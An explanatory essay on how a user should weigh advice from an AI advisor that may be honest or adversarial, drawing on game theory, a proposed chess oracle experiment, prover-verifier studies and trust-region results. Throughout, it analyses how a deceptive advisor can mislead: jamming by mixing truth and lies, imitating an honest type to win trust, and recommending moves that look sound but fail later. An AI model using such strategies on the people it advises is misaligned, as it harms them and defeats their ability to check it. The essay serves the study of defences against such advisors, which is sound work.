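# Taking advice from a system that may be honest or deceptive

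## The problem: an advisor whose aims the user cannot see

People often have to act on advice from someone who knows more than they do and whose motives they can only guess at. A patient cannot check most of what a surgeon tells her about an operation, and an investor cannot see why a broker favours one fund over another. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have modelled such situations since the early 1980s. AI safety researchers began studying them more recently, because an AI system may come to know far more than the people who consult it while its aims remain hard to inspect. In these models, the *user* is the person or program that receives advice and makes the decision, and the *advisor* is the better-informed party that sends the advice. An *honest advisor* wants the user to do well, while an *adversarial advisor* wants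 her to do as badly as possible. When the advisor is a program, "wants" means only that its training rewarded it for producing that result.

### A test case in chess

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of the problem that a laboratory could set up. A chess player is randomly assigned one of two advisors, both far stronger at chess than she or her opponent. One always aims to help her win, and the other always aims to make her lose by recommending moves that look reasonable enough to follow but raise her chance of losing. She knows the probability of getting each advisor but not which one she has.

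The experiment was motivated by an interest in "oracles", powerful AI systems whose makers let them do nothing except exchange messages over a controlled channel. Such a system can still give bad answers, and people who believed them could do themselves a great deal of harm, so part of the protection has to come from people not fully trusting what they read. The experiment therefore studies a player's uncertainty about which advisor she has. If she knew, she would simply obey the honest one and ignore the deceptive one.

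Miller and colleagues also wanted the advice to be unreliable enough that a player would do better by ignoring every recommendation than by following every one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a player wins 50 per cent of her games alone, 90 per cent when she always follows an honest advisor, and 5 per cent when she always follows an adversarial one. If 40 per cent of advisors are honest, following every recommendation gives her a win rate of 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 5 = 39 per cent. She would win 50 per cent by ignoring the advice, and can do better than that only by telling good advice from bad.

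They called the probability of honesty below which a trained player stops listening the critical result. A threshold of 40 per cent would be worse news for people who may one day consult a powerful oracle than a threshold of 20 per cent. A player who still benefits from an advisor with a 25 per cent chance of honesty has found some way to separate good advice from bad. The proposal suggests that the best policy might be to follow only the moves whose point she can understand, in which case comprehensibility might be the key to handling oracles in general. It might matter more how long the messages are, whether she can ask questions, or how wide the gap in skill has grown.

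The training uses AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. The four programs are the player, the honest advisor, the adversarial advisor and the opponent. Before every move, the advisor sends a message, which might contain one suggested move, several, or moves with reasons. The advisors are stronger because they get more computing power. Over millions of games, the player learns how to treat advice, while each advisor learns how to influence a player that is also learning.

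The opponent trains only against itself, outside that loop. This keeps the game theory manageable and fits the intended use. People with a powerful oracle would probably begin by asking it about the natural world, which behaves the same whether or not somebody has an advisor.

Measuring how much the advice helps requires a player and an opponent of equal strength. The proposed experiment would compare the two without advice and even them out by adjusting their computing power. This would be necessary even if both started as copies of one program, because the player's own chess would drift during its games with the advisors. To test whether the player listens to advice, the experiment would have it commit to a move before seeing the advice, then let it keep that move or switch to one the advisor proposed. A player in a nearly lost position has little to lose, though, and would sensibly follow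 any advisor. To account for this, the experiment could track the player's own estimate of its chances, or use a version of go in which the margin of victory counts, so that a bad position can always get worse.

Once the advisors existed, people could take the player's role. An adversarial advisor would then need to understand human players as well as chess, because whether a losing move looks good depends on how they read the board.

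All of this is a design for an experiment. The 40 and 20 per cent figures are examples of possible results, not estimates.

### What researchers have built since

No published system appears to follow the full design, though its honest half exists. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) measured how much a strong chess engine's help improves a weaker engine's results. A single well-timed move raised the weaker engine's average score from 0.51 to 0.66 under one rule for picking the moment and to 0.71 under a better rule, and two moves raised it to 0.822. A player who ignores an honest advisor gives up gains of about that size. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) studies advice for human players that accounts for the mistakes they will make afterwards, since the objectively best move can lead to a position the player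 cannot handle.

Human volunteers played the advisors in *Deception Chess*, a series of online chess games involving deceptive advice. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) studied chess teams that were made up of language models (programs that learn from text to produce text) and might include an impostor. They observed that earlier chess work with such models had not addressed deception.

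The closest precedent for the proposed training is *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study that used school math word problems. The researchers trained one large language model to write solutions in two roles, with equal odds of each. They rewarded it for correct and convincing solutions in the "helpful" role, and for wrong and convincing ones in the "sneaky" role. A much smaller model, the verifier, judged how convincing each solution was. After each round, the researchers trained the verifier afresh on a mixture that included the newest solutions, then trained the large model against it again.

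In later rounds, the sneaky role needed more training before its wrong solutions convinced the verifier. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as the rounds went on, and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The second finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. The helpful role also solved fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided most of that loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that a verifier could check it. The rewriting model was again given a faithful or a sneaky role at equal odds. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9 per cent of the time, against 57.0 for the solver. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people.

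It is doubtful how far this applies to the chess player. A written solution contains its whole argument, and the researchers knew the right answer to every training problem. The chess player has to decide right away whether to play a suggested move, though any flaw in it may not show until several moves later.

### Types, beliefs and messages

Game theorists use *type* for what the advisor knows about itself and the user does not. Here, the type is the advisor's aim. The *probability of honesty*, α, is how likely the user thinks it is that the advisor is honest before she hears the advice. In the chess game, the random draw fixes α. In other settings, she has to estimate it, often from very little evidence.

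She uses Bayes' rule to revise α when she observes something. She multiplies the probability of each type by the probability that this type would have produced what she saw, then divides each product by the sum of the products. Suppose α, her probability that the advisor is honest, is 0.40, and she checks one recommendation and finds it sound. She believes that an honest advisor gives sound advice 95 per cent of the time, and that an adversarial one does so half the time, to stay believable. The products are 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 and 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, so α rises to 0.38 / 0.68, or about 0.56. If the recommendation had been bad, α would have fallen to 0.02 / 0.32, or about 0.06.

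The problem is that the adversarial advisor chooses the 50 per cent figure. If that advisor gave sound advice 95 per cent of the time, as the honest one does, a sound recommendation would leave her at 0.40, where she started. She cannot treat the advisor's behaviour as fixed, as she might the error rate of a thermometer. The meaning of a message depends on what each type of advisor would send, which in turn depends on how she will respond.

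An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs such that no party gains by changing its own strategy, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. (The rule does not determine beliefs after a message that no type ever sends.) In a *pooling* equilibrium, all types send the same message, so the user learns nothing about which type she faces. She does learn the type in a *separating* equilibrium, where each type sends a different message. A *deceptive advisor*, one that hides its aim, has good reason to prefer pooling. It may also mix truth and lies so that its messages carry no information, which is called *jamming*.

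Whether messages can reveal an advisor's type depends heavily on what the advisor must sacrifice to send them. *Cheap talk* consists of messages that require no sacrifice, bind no one and cannot be checked. "I want you to win" is cheap talk, since either chess advisor can say it. A *costly signal* is an act that requires a greater sacrifice from one type than from another, so it can reveal the type.

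Miller and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which the user must open two doors in turn. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. The advisor knows what is behind each door and suggests one before each choice. With ten doors, a great prize worth 10 and a small prize worth 1, a separating equilibrium exists provided α is not too low. In this equilibrium, the honest advisor suggests the door with the great prize first, and the user opens it. If she finds the prize, she trusts the next suggestion; otherwise she ignores it.

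An adversarial advisor could win her trust the same way, but it would have to give her 10 to keep her from a prize worth 1. It does better by naming an empty door, which leaves her to pick at random among the other nine and win 11/9, or about 1.2, on average. So if the advisor leads her to the great prize, that is good evidence that it is honest.

Now suppose one of the empty doors hides a trap that lowers the user's payoff by 100, but only if she opens that door second. If leading her to the great prize still earned her trust, the adversarial advisor would do it, giving up 10 to inflict a loss of 100. There is no separating equilibrium, because the adversarial advisor would copy anything an honest one could do to earn her trust. If both types lead her to the great prize, she learns nothing about which type she faces, and following the second suggestion beats picking at random among the remaining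 nine doors only if α is above about 0.88. Leading her to the great prize is therefore almost no evidence of honesty here, although it was proof in the first game, and the only difference between the games is how much a deceiver can gain later.

### Adversarial and partisan advisors

Many advisors a user has reason to distrust do not want her to fail. A broker wants to sell his fund, and is happy if it also suits the client. A *partisan advisor* wants one particular action taken, whether or not it is good for the user. Miller and colleagues suggest a chess variant with a deceptive advisor whose only objective is the capture of the opponent's queen at some point in the game.

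A formula in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) shows how close together the two kinds lie on paper. The advisor's payoff there is

U = I + ε U_human,

where I equals 1 if the human chooses the advisor's answer and 0 if not, U_human is the human's own payoff, and ε is a number that measures altruism. With ε above zero the advisor cares about the human's success. With ε at zero it cares only about being followed, and with ε below zero it prefers her to be wrong, which makes it adversarial. Letting ε vary with the true state of the world gives an advisor with a bias towards one state, which is partisan.

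An advisor that wants a particular answer behaves differently from an adversarial one, which wants the user to be wrong. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) trains a program that is rewarded for getting the answer "yes", regardless of the truth. When the truth is "yes", this advisor and the user want the same thing. If such an advisor recommended "no" and had nothing to gain from seeming impartial, the user could believe it, just as a client can usually believe a broker who tells her not to buy. The user has no such reason to believe an adversarial advisor, whatever it recommends. If it always recommended the worse of two options, a user who knew its type would take the other one, so it has to be unpredictable.

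An adversarial AI can also do damage without recommending anything harmful. *Friend or Foe* (2025), which models delegation to an AI that may be aligned or adversarial, finds that the adversarial AI's best response is to report that a piece of data is uninformative when it is not, so a treatment that the data could have guided never takes place.

Experiments on advice from language models do not always use an adversary in this strict sense. In consultancy, a model argues for an answer that the experimenters have assigned to it, and a judge questions it and then decides. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) ran every question once with the right answer assigned and once with the wrong one. The consultant defends its answer in both runs, and the judge cannot tell which run she is in. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) points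 out that when the judge sees no evidence contradicting the consultant, she cannot tell whether none exists or a dishonest consultant is hiding it.

### When the user knows the bias

The standard model of cheap talk, from the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 paper *Strategic Information Transmission*, deals with a milder case, in which the advisor's interests differ from the user's by a fixed amount that the user knows. The state of the world is a number ω, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the advisor sees it. The user picks an action a and wants it as close to ω as possible, with payoff −(a − ω)². The advisor wants the action a little higher, at ω + b, where b is its bias, and its payoff is −(a − ω − b)².

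Full honesty cannot be an equilibrium. If the user took every number at face value, the advisor would add b to it. If she then subtracted b, the advisor would have reason to add 2b, and so on without end. Vague messages avoid this escalation. Suppose the advisor reports only which of several intervals contains ω, and the user responds with the midpoint of that interval. The advisor will report correctly as long as it is indifferent between the two neighbouring midpoints when ω lies exactly on a boundary. Its preferred action there, the boundary plus b, must then lie halfway between those midpoints, so each interval has to be longer than the one below it by 4b. Because the intervals keep growing, N of them fit between 0 and 1 only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

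| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Where the boundaries fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 |

At a bias of 0.12, the advisor can credibly convey at most whether the state is below or above 0.26, and the user responds with 0.13 or 0.63 respectively. At a bias of 0.25 or more, not even two intervals fit, so the advisor can't credibly convey anything. At every bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the user ignores all advice and the advisor therefore has no reason to say anything in particular.

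Language models do not play this way by default. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in the advisor's role, telling them the state, the bias and the payoff rule. The models mostly reported the true state plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports lay within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver calibrated on a model's earlier messages can subtract the bias and recover the state, so the exaggeration gained the advisor nothing. Some of the models could state the correct intervals when the prompt told them how many there were, but none adopted them unprompted. Hasani Balyani and colleagues caution that the vaguer strategy would have earned a lower payoff against a calibrated receiver, so their experiment does not show what the models would do where vagueness earns a higher one.

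The correction works only because the receiver has learned the pattern. If an advisor with the same habits reports 0.60 and the user knows its bias is 0.12, she can infer that the state is 0.48. If the bias is just as likely to be −0.12, the state is either 0.48 or 0.72, and her best single guess, 0.60, is off by 0.12 either way. She loses more than precision if the advisor may be adversarial. Crawford and Sobel's advisor can convey some information because it is also worse off when the action is far from the state. A known adversary does not share that interest, so she should expect to gain nothing from its messages. An adversary's messages influence her only while she thinks an honest advisor might have sent them. Each message is then evidence about both the state of the world and the advisor's aim, and an advisor that understands this can choose its words for the impression they will make.

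## Whether to follow a single recommendation

Suppose the user has one decision to make and will never hear from the advisor again. An adversarial advisor then cannot gain future trust by telling the truth. It may still tell the truth some of the time, because a user who knew that it always lied could benefit from its lies.

### One prize behind N doors

Miller and colleagues consider a player who must open one of N doors. One door hides a prize, the advisor knows which, and the player cannot judge the advice at all. They conclude that she should follow the advice whenever α, her probability that the advisor is honest, is greater than 1/N. With ten doors, the threshold is 10 per cent, so she should follow the advice even if she thinks the advisor is 85 per cent likely to be adversarial.

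An honest advisor names the door with the prize. If she always opens the named door, she wins whenever the advisor is honest, so her chance of winning is at least α whatever an adversarial advisor does. A random guess wins with probability 1/N. In the example, she has at least a 15 per cent chance if she follows the advice and a 10 per cent chance if she guesses.

The threshold is this low partly because a bad suggestion leaves her no worse off than a bad guess. Suppose instead that there are four doors, with a prize worth 10 behind one, a trap that loses her 10 behind another, and nothing behind the other two. A random guess is worth 0 on average. Following the advice gains her 10 if the advisor is honest and can lose her 10 if it is adversarial, so she can be sure that following beats guessing on average only if α is above 1/2. Without the trap, α would only need to be above 1/4.

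### Why doing the opposite fails

When α is below 1/N, the user might treat the advice as a warning and avoid the named door. This would help if an adversarial advisor always named an empty door. With four doors, no trap and an α of 0.1, the named door would then hide the prize 10 per cent of the time, and each of the other three would hide it 30 per cent of the time. Picking one of those three would give her a better chance than the 25 per cent she gets from guessing.

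An adversarial advisor that expects this will sometimes name the right door. If it does so with probability q, the chance that the named door hides the prize is

0.1 + 0.9q,

which equals 0.25 when q is 1/6. As long as the advisor chooses evenly among the empty doors when it lies, the other three doors have a 25 per cent chance each as well. Every door is as likely as it was before the advisor spoke, so the message is worthless. This is jamming in its simplest form. If the advisor told the truth more often than one time in six, she would gain by following it, and if it told the truth less often, she would gain by avoiding the door it named. At exactly one in six she gains nothing either way, even if she knows the figure.

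Suppose there are N doors and the advisor is honest with probability α. To jam the recommendation, so that every door is equally likely to be right, an adversarial advisor must name the right door with probability (1/N − α)/(1 − α). This falls to zero as α rises to 1/N. Above that point jamming fails, because the named door remains the most likely even if the adversarial advisor always lies. With four doors and α at 0.3, for example, the named door then has a 30 per cent chance of being right and each of the others about 23 per cent.

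This analysis assumes that an advisor that is not honest tries to hurt the user and anticipates what she will do. If it were broken and named doors at random, the named door would hide the prize with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 32.5 per cent, and she should follow the advice even at α = 0.1. She has the same 32.5 per cent chance if she follows every suggestion from a partisan advisor that always names door 3 to get it opened. Only an honest advisor would name any other door, so those suggestions are certain to be right. A suggestion of door 3 is right 27 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 25 per cent for a guess. In either case, ignoring the advice for fear of an adversary lowers her chance of finding the prize by 7.5 percentage points.

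Whether to accept that loss depends on how much she knows about the ways an advisor can go wrong. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) assume that she knows nothing about them. In their model, with probability α the advisor truthfully reports what it knows, and otherwise it may send any message. The user looks for the decision rule with the highest guaranteed average payoff, so she plans for the most damaging messages possible. They justify this on the grounds that she cannot rule out any output from a misaligned AI, and do not claim that such an AI would be trying to harm her.

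Planning for the worst case is also less wasteful than it sounds. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the user can guarantee herself as much as she could if she knew in advance that the misaligned advisor would use its most damaging strategy. This holds when the number of possible reports and the number of things she might privately know are both finite. In the four-door example, she can guarantee herself 25 per cent by guessing, and knowing that the adversarial advisor tells the truth one time in six would not raise that guarantee.

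### When the user already has a view

Most users can do better than a random guess. Suppose a user can answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time by herself. The advisor knows the answer, but always gives the wrong one if it is adversarial. If she follows the advice, she is right with probability α, the probability that the advisor is honest. She should therefore follow it only if α is above 0.6. If α is 0.55, she should answer the question herself, even though the advisor is more likely to be honest than not.

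The same comparison works for any decision in which she either obeys or ignores the advice. Let S be her average result alone, H her result when she obeys an honest advisor, and A her result when she obeys an adversarial one. Obeying is better when αH + (1 − α)A is greater than S, that is, when

α > (S − A) / (H − A).

| Decision | Alone (S) | Obeying an honest advisor (H) | Obeying an adversarial advisor (A) | Obey if α is above |
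|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four doors, one prize | 25% | 100% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Yes-or-no question | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Chess, even position | 50% | 90% | 5% | 0.53 |
| Chess, nearly lost position | 2% | 40% | 0% | 0.05 |

The chess figures are invented, and those for the even position come from the earlier example. In the nearly lost position, the player should follow a recommendation even from an advisor that is 90 per cent likely to be adversarial.

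A user who is right 60 per cent of the time on average may do better by following the advice on only some questions. Suppose that on half the questions she has no idea and is right 50 per cent of the time, that on the other half she is right 70 per cent of the time, and that she can tell the two kinds apart. If α is 0.55, she can follow the advice when she has no idea and rely on herself otherwise. She is then right at least 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if she ignores all the advice and possibly only 55 per cent if she follows all of it.

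### Accepting or rejecting

In many decisions, one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Dworczak and Smolin solve the problem for a user who has two options, such as accepting or rejecting an application, and no information of her own about the particular case. Rejecting gives her a payoff of zero. Accepting would benefit her in some cases and hurt her in others, and the advisor has evidence about which kind of case she faces.

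Let G be her expected gain per application if she accepted exactly those that the advisor's evidence favours. Let L be her expected loss per application if she accepted exactly those that it counts against. Both are averages over all applications, including the ones she would reject. If she obeys the advisor, she earns G when it is honest and can lose L when it is adversarial, so she can count on αG − (1 − α)L. Without the advisor, she could reject everything and earn 0, or accept everything and earn G − L. Obeying has to beat both:

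αG − (1 − α)L > 0, which means α > L/(L + G);

αG − (1 − α)L > G − L, which means α > G/(L + G).

She should therefore obey if α is greater than max(L, G)/(L + G), and otherwise ignore the advisor completely.

Suppose half the applications would gain her 4 each and the other half would lose her 2 each. Then G is 2, L is 1 and the threshold is 2/3. If she accepts everyone, she earns an average of 1 per application. With α at 0.6, obeying guarantees her only 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, so she should go on accepting everyone. With α at 0.7, it guarantees her 1.1, so she should obey. The threshold depends only on the totals G and L. If one application in ten would gain her 20 and the other nine would lose her about 1.11 each, G and L would again be 2 and 1, and the threshold would still be 2/3.

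She gains nothing by compromising, for example by accepting most of the recommended applications and a few of the others to limit the damage from an adversarial advisor. Her guaranteed payoff is a linear function of the two proportions she accepts, so the best choice is always at an extreme, which means accepting everyone, rejecting everyone or following every recommendation. Partial trust becomes useful when she has a wider range of actions or information of her own, and the trust region describes how much she should trust the advisor.

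The threshold is lowest, at 1/2, when G and L are equal. It rises as they move further apart, because a fixed policy then gets her most of what good advice could. With G at 9 and L at 1, accepting everyone earns her 8, compared with 9 from always following an honest advisor, so she should listen only if α is above 0.9.

*Friend or Foe* reaches a related conclusion about an AI that decides which patients to treat. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms. The designer knows what share of each group of patients would benefit, but not which patients. She fixes how many people to treat in each group, limits how much the AI's data can reveal, and lets the AI choose the individuals. If she gives the worst case a lot of weight, she relies on the AI only in groups where close to half the patients would benefit. As she gives it less weight, she also relies on the AI in groups where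 the share is further from half.

Without those safeguards, following the advisor requires great confidence in it when 95 per cent of a group would benefit from treatment, because treating everyone would already be right for 19 patients in 20. If the AI knew exactly who would benefit, G would be 0.95 and L would be 0.05, so Dworczak and Smolin's rule would require α to be above 0.95.

### The lowest useful probability of honesty

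An adversarial advisor can make its advice useless while leaving some information in it. In the applications example, with G at 2, L at 1 and α at 0.6, the adversarial advisor could recommend every bad application and recommend against three quarters of the good ones. When the user hears a recommendation to reject, the probability that the application is good falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Accepting it is then worth (1/3) × 4 − (2/3) × 2 = 0 on average, the same as rejecting it, so the advice gives her no reason to depart from accepting every application.

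Making the advice useless for every possible decision is harder for the adversarial advisor, because each message must leave the decision-maker's beliefs exactly where they were. Dworczak and Smolin define *minimal viable alignment* as the highest α at which an adversarial advisor can do this. At or below this value, having the advisor guarantees her no gain in any decision. Above it, she can guarantee herself some gain in every decision where even a slight change of belief is worth something to her. They prove that when the world can be in N different states, this value lies between 1/N and 1/2, so with two states it is exactly 1/2.

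Suppose the answer to a question is yes or no, the advisor knows it, and the probability α that the advisor is honest is 0.25. An honest advisor always gives the right answer. If an adversarial advisor lies two times in three, the user hears the right answer with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5. She is then as likely to hear "yes" when the answer is no as when it is yes, so the advice gives her no reason to change her belief, whatever it was. As α rises, the adversarial advisor has to lie more often to keep the advice uninformative, and at 0.5 it has to lie every time. Above 0.5, the user is more likely to hear the right answer than the wrong one even if the adversarial advisor always lies.

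Jamming is harder when there are more states. Suppose the advisor knows which of N states is the true one. An honest advisor always names the true state, so the user hears it named with probability at least α. For that name to carry no information, she must hear it equally often in every other state. Jamming therefore requires that, in any given state, she hears each of the N names with probability at least α. Those probabilities add up to 1, so jamming is impossible if α is above 1/N. The threshold for the doors follows, since each door is a state.

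When α is above 1/2, an adversarial advisor cannot jam completely. To cancel a message that moves the user's belief in one direction, it has to send the same message in cases where the truth would move her belief the other way. Both types of advisor have the same evidence, and the adversarial one is present less than half the time, so it cannot send the message in enough of those cases.

The threshold lies between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the advisor might know. Dworczak and Smolin show that if the advisor can arrive at K different beliefs, none of which is a weighted combination of the others, the threshold is 1/K. An advisor that knows exactly which of four doors hides the prize has four possible beliefs, so the threshold is 1/4. If it knows only whether the prize is in the left pair or the right pair, it has two possible beliefs, and the threshold is 1/2, although there are still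 four doors. A user who picks one door from the recommended pair wins with probability at least α/2. This guarantee is better than the 1/4 chance from a random guess only if α is above 1/2.

Jamming is easier for an adversarial advisor when each truth has a natural opposite. Dworczak and Smolin describe an advisor whose possible beliefs lie symmetrically around a central point, so it can always report the opposite belief. The threshold is then 1/2, regardless of the number of states. An advisor concealing which of 100 doors has a prize behind it can't do this, because none of the 99 wrong answers cancels the truth by itself.

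### Why two options can require more than one half

The theorem guarantees a gain only when even slight changes of belief are worth something. A user with two options often gains nothing from a slight change. In the yes-or-no question, suppose the answer is yes 60 per cent of the time, so she is right 60 per cent of the time by answering yes, and suppose α is 0.55. If the adversarial advisor always lies, her probability of yes rises to about 65 per cent when she hears "yes" and falls to about 55 per cent when she hears "no". The message is informative, as the theorem implies for any α above 1/2, but she would answer yes in both cases. If she could choose how much money to bet on her answer, she could bet less after hearing "no", and the advice would be worth having.

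Having few options matters even more when there are many states. Suppose an illness has 100 equally likely causes, each with its own treatment that has no effect on patients with a different cause. A doctor who can choose among all 100 treatments should follow an advisor that knows the cause if α is above 1/100. But if she has no information of her own and can only decide whether to operate, the threshold is at least 1/2 and usually higher, even if the advisor knows the same thing.

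Dworczak and Smolin call their results cautiously optimistic, since a user can benefit from an AI even if misalignment is serious and frequent. The theorem does not give the size of the benefit, which may be tiny close to the threshold. With 100 doors and α at 0.02, following the advice raises the user's chance of finding the prize from 1 per cent to 2 per cent.

### Following only advice the user can check

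So far the user has been able to judge only the advisor, but often she can partly judge the advice too. Miller and colleagues suggest studying this with a task in which she chooses the inputs to a mathematical function and her payoff is the output. The advisor suggests inputs, and the experimenter can vary how easily the user can predict their output.

This example reuses the invented figures from the even chess position. By herself, she finds an input worth 50. The best input is worth 90, and an adversarial advisor wants her to choose one worth 5. If α is 0.4, always obeying can leave her with as little as 39 on average, which is less than she gets by herself.

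If she can calculate any output quickly, an adversarial advisor can only waste a little of her time. She calculates the output for the suggested input and uses that input only if it does better than her own. She gets 90 when the advisor is honest and keeps her 50 when it is adversarial, for an average of 66. The only threshold for α comes from the time spent checking. If each check took 2 off what she gets, the advisor would be worth consulting whenever it had more than a 5 per cent chance of being honest.

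Suppose instead that she can calculate outputs only for a limited set of inputs, the best of which is worth 75. Miller and colleagues expect an honest advisor to search within that set. If she follows only suggestions she can check, she averages 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 50 = 60, which is better than either ignoring the advisor or obeying it blindly. She gives up 15 points whenever the advisor is honest and could have led her to the best input, but blind obedience would be better only if α were above 0.75.

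Miller and colleagues find the case in which she can only estimate the output the most interesting. Suppose she estimates that a suggested input is worth 60. If somebody had picked the input at random, that estimate would be sensible and she would have reason to prefer the input to her own. But an honest advisor might have chosen it because it is really worth 90, and an adversarial one because it is worth 5 but looks like 60. If each type would have been equally likely to offer her an input that looks this good, its expected value is 39, and she should turn it down.

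A check that usually works raises the same difficulty. Suppose she follows only suggestions that pass her check, and an adversarial advisor gets a bad one past it with probability f. Her average falls from 60 to 60 − 27f, so checking beats ignoring the advisor only if f is below about 0.37. She cannot estimate f by trying the check on random suggestions, because an adversarial advisor does not choose at random. If the check wrongly passes one bad suggestion in a thousand, an advisor that can search through a million bad suggestions will find about a thousand that pass.

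The suggestion that a chess player should follow only the moves she understands protects her only if she can trace a move's consequences far enough to find any flaw. Miller and colleagues expect an adversarial advisor to steer the game towards positions where a move looks good but turns out to be bad several moves later. If she merely recognises a familiar kind of good move, the advisor may have chosen it because it would look good to her.

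## How far to let advice move a decision

Many decisions let users follow advice part of the way. An investor can put a little money into a fund or a lot, and a doctor who hears that a tumour is probably malignant can order another test before she operates. A chess player who is advised to make a particular move, by contrast, can only play it or refuse it.

### The trust region

Dworczak and Smolin work out how far a cautious user should move. In their model, the advisor reports its beliefs, meaning the probability it gives to each possible state of the world. As before, it is truthful with probability α, and the user plans for the worst otherwise. She therefore scores every rule she could follow by

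α × (average payoff if the advisor is honest) + (1 − α) × (average payoff against the most damaging reports),

and adopts the rule with the highest score.

The best rule always has the same form, built on a set of beliefs called the trust region. If the advisor's report falls inside the region, the decision-maker combines it with her own evidence by Bayes' rule, as she would if she knew the advisor was honest. If the report falls outside, she acts as though the advisor had reported the nearest belief inside the region.

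Suppose the question is yes or no, and the trust region runs from a 0.33 to a 0.67 probability of yes. If the advisor reports 0.60, she acts on 0.60. If it reports 0.90 or 0.99, she acts on 0.67.

She gives her own evidence full weight. Suppose yes and no were equally likely at first, and she has run a test that gives the right answer three times in four. The test points to yes, which makes the odds 3 to 1. If she fully believed an advisor's report of 0.90, she would multiply those odds by 9 and get 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96. Using the trust region, she multiplies them by only about 2 and ends up at 0.86. If her test had pointed to no, it would have outweighed the report and left her at 0.41, whereas full belief in the advisor would have put her at 0.75.

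The trusted belief "nearest" to a report m is the belief m′ that would lose her the least payoff if she acted on it and m were correct. Mathematicians call this loss a Bregman distance. With two states, the nearest trusted belief is always the closer end of an interval. With more states, which belief is nearest depends on the decision, because a small change in belief can matter a great deal if it leads her to a very different action. The region can then have a complicated shape, and Dworczak and Smolin do not expect to find a usable general formula for it.

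The paper's example is a radiology clinic that uses a program to estimate the probability that a scan shows cancer. The clinic uses middling estimates unchanged, but replaces very high or very low ones with the nearest limit of a trusted range, so that a near-certain estimate counts as strong evidence but not as proof. To be more certain than those limits allow, the clinic would need support from another source, such as a follow-up test or a second reader.

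### Why the rule takes this form

An adversarial advisor can send any report it likes, so the damage it can do depends only on which responses the user is prepared to make, not on which report triggers which response. Once she has chosen a set of responses, she can match reports to them as if the advisor were honest. She should answer each report with the response in the set that would serve her best if the report were true. When the set includes the best possible response to a report, this amounts to believing the report.

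Two more steps complete the proof. First, every response in the collection should be the best one for some belief, because she could replace any other response with one that does better in every state. Second, she can fill any gaps in the region. If she is willing to act on beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6, she can add the responses to the beliefs in between, because an adversarial advisor can do no more damage with those than with the original two.

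She still has to choose how large the region of beliefs should be. A larger region helps her if the advisor is honest and hurts her if it is adversarial. Extreme beliefs are the last worth adding, because an honest advisor seldom holds them and an adversarial one would report them whenever they would do the most harm.

### A worked case with two states

Suppose the user has to state a probability, a, that the answer is yes. She loses (1 − a)² if the answer is yes and a² if it is no, so she does best on average by stating what she believes. The two answers are equally likely at first, so without advice she states 0.5 and loses 0.25. An honest advisor's belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so if the user knew that her advisor was honest, she would lose 1/6 on average, or about 0.167.

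Dworczak and Smolin give no numbers for this case, so the figures below are new calculations from their equilibrium conditions. The problem is symmetric, so the trust region runs from some lower limit x to 1 − x. An adversarial advisor pushes the user as far from the truth as the region allows. If it believes yes is more likely than no, it reports x or less, and otherwise it reports 1 − x or more.

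The condition for the lower limit is that x must equal the advisor's average belief on all the occasions when the user ends up acting on x. There are two kinds of occasion. An honest advisor has a belief below x with probability x, and those beliefs average x/2. An adversarial advisor has a belief above 1/2 half the time, and those beliefs average 3/4. Therefore

x = [α·x²/2 + (1 − α)·3/8] / [α·x + (1 − α)/2].

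Multiplying out gives

4αx² + 4(1 − α)x − 3(1 − α) = 0,

and the positive solution is

x = [√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / 2α.

The condition for the upper limit gives 1 − x. Both loss columns in the table show what the losses would be if every dishonest advisor did as much damage as it could against the rule in question.

| α | Trust region | Share of honest reports outside it | Average loss if she believes every report | Average loss with the trust region |
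|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 90% | 0.400 | 0.247 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 65% | 0.283 | 0.225 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 48% | 0.225 | 0.203 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 16% | 0.173 | 0.172 |

At an α of 0.8, believing every report gives her a larger loss than ignoring the advisor, which gives a loss of 0.25. She can still gain modestly from the advice by limiting how far it moves her, which lowers her loss to 0.225. If she knew the advisor was honest, her loss would be 0.167. At an α of 0.5 or less, the region shrinks to the single point 0.5 and she ignores the advisor, in line with the theorem on minimal viable alignment.

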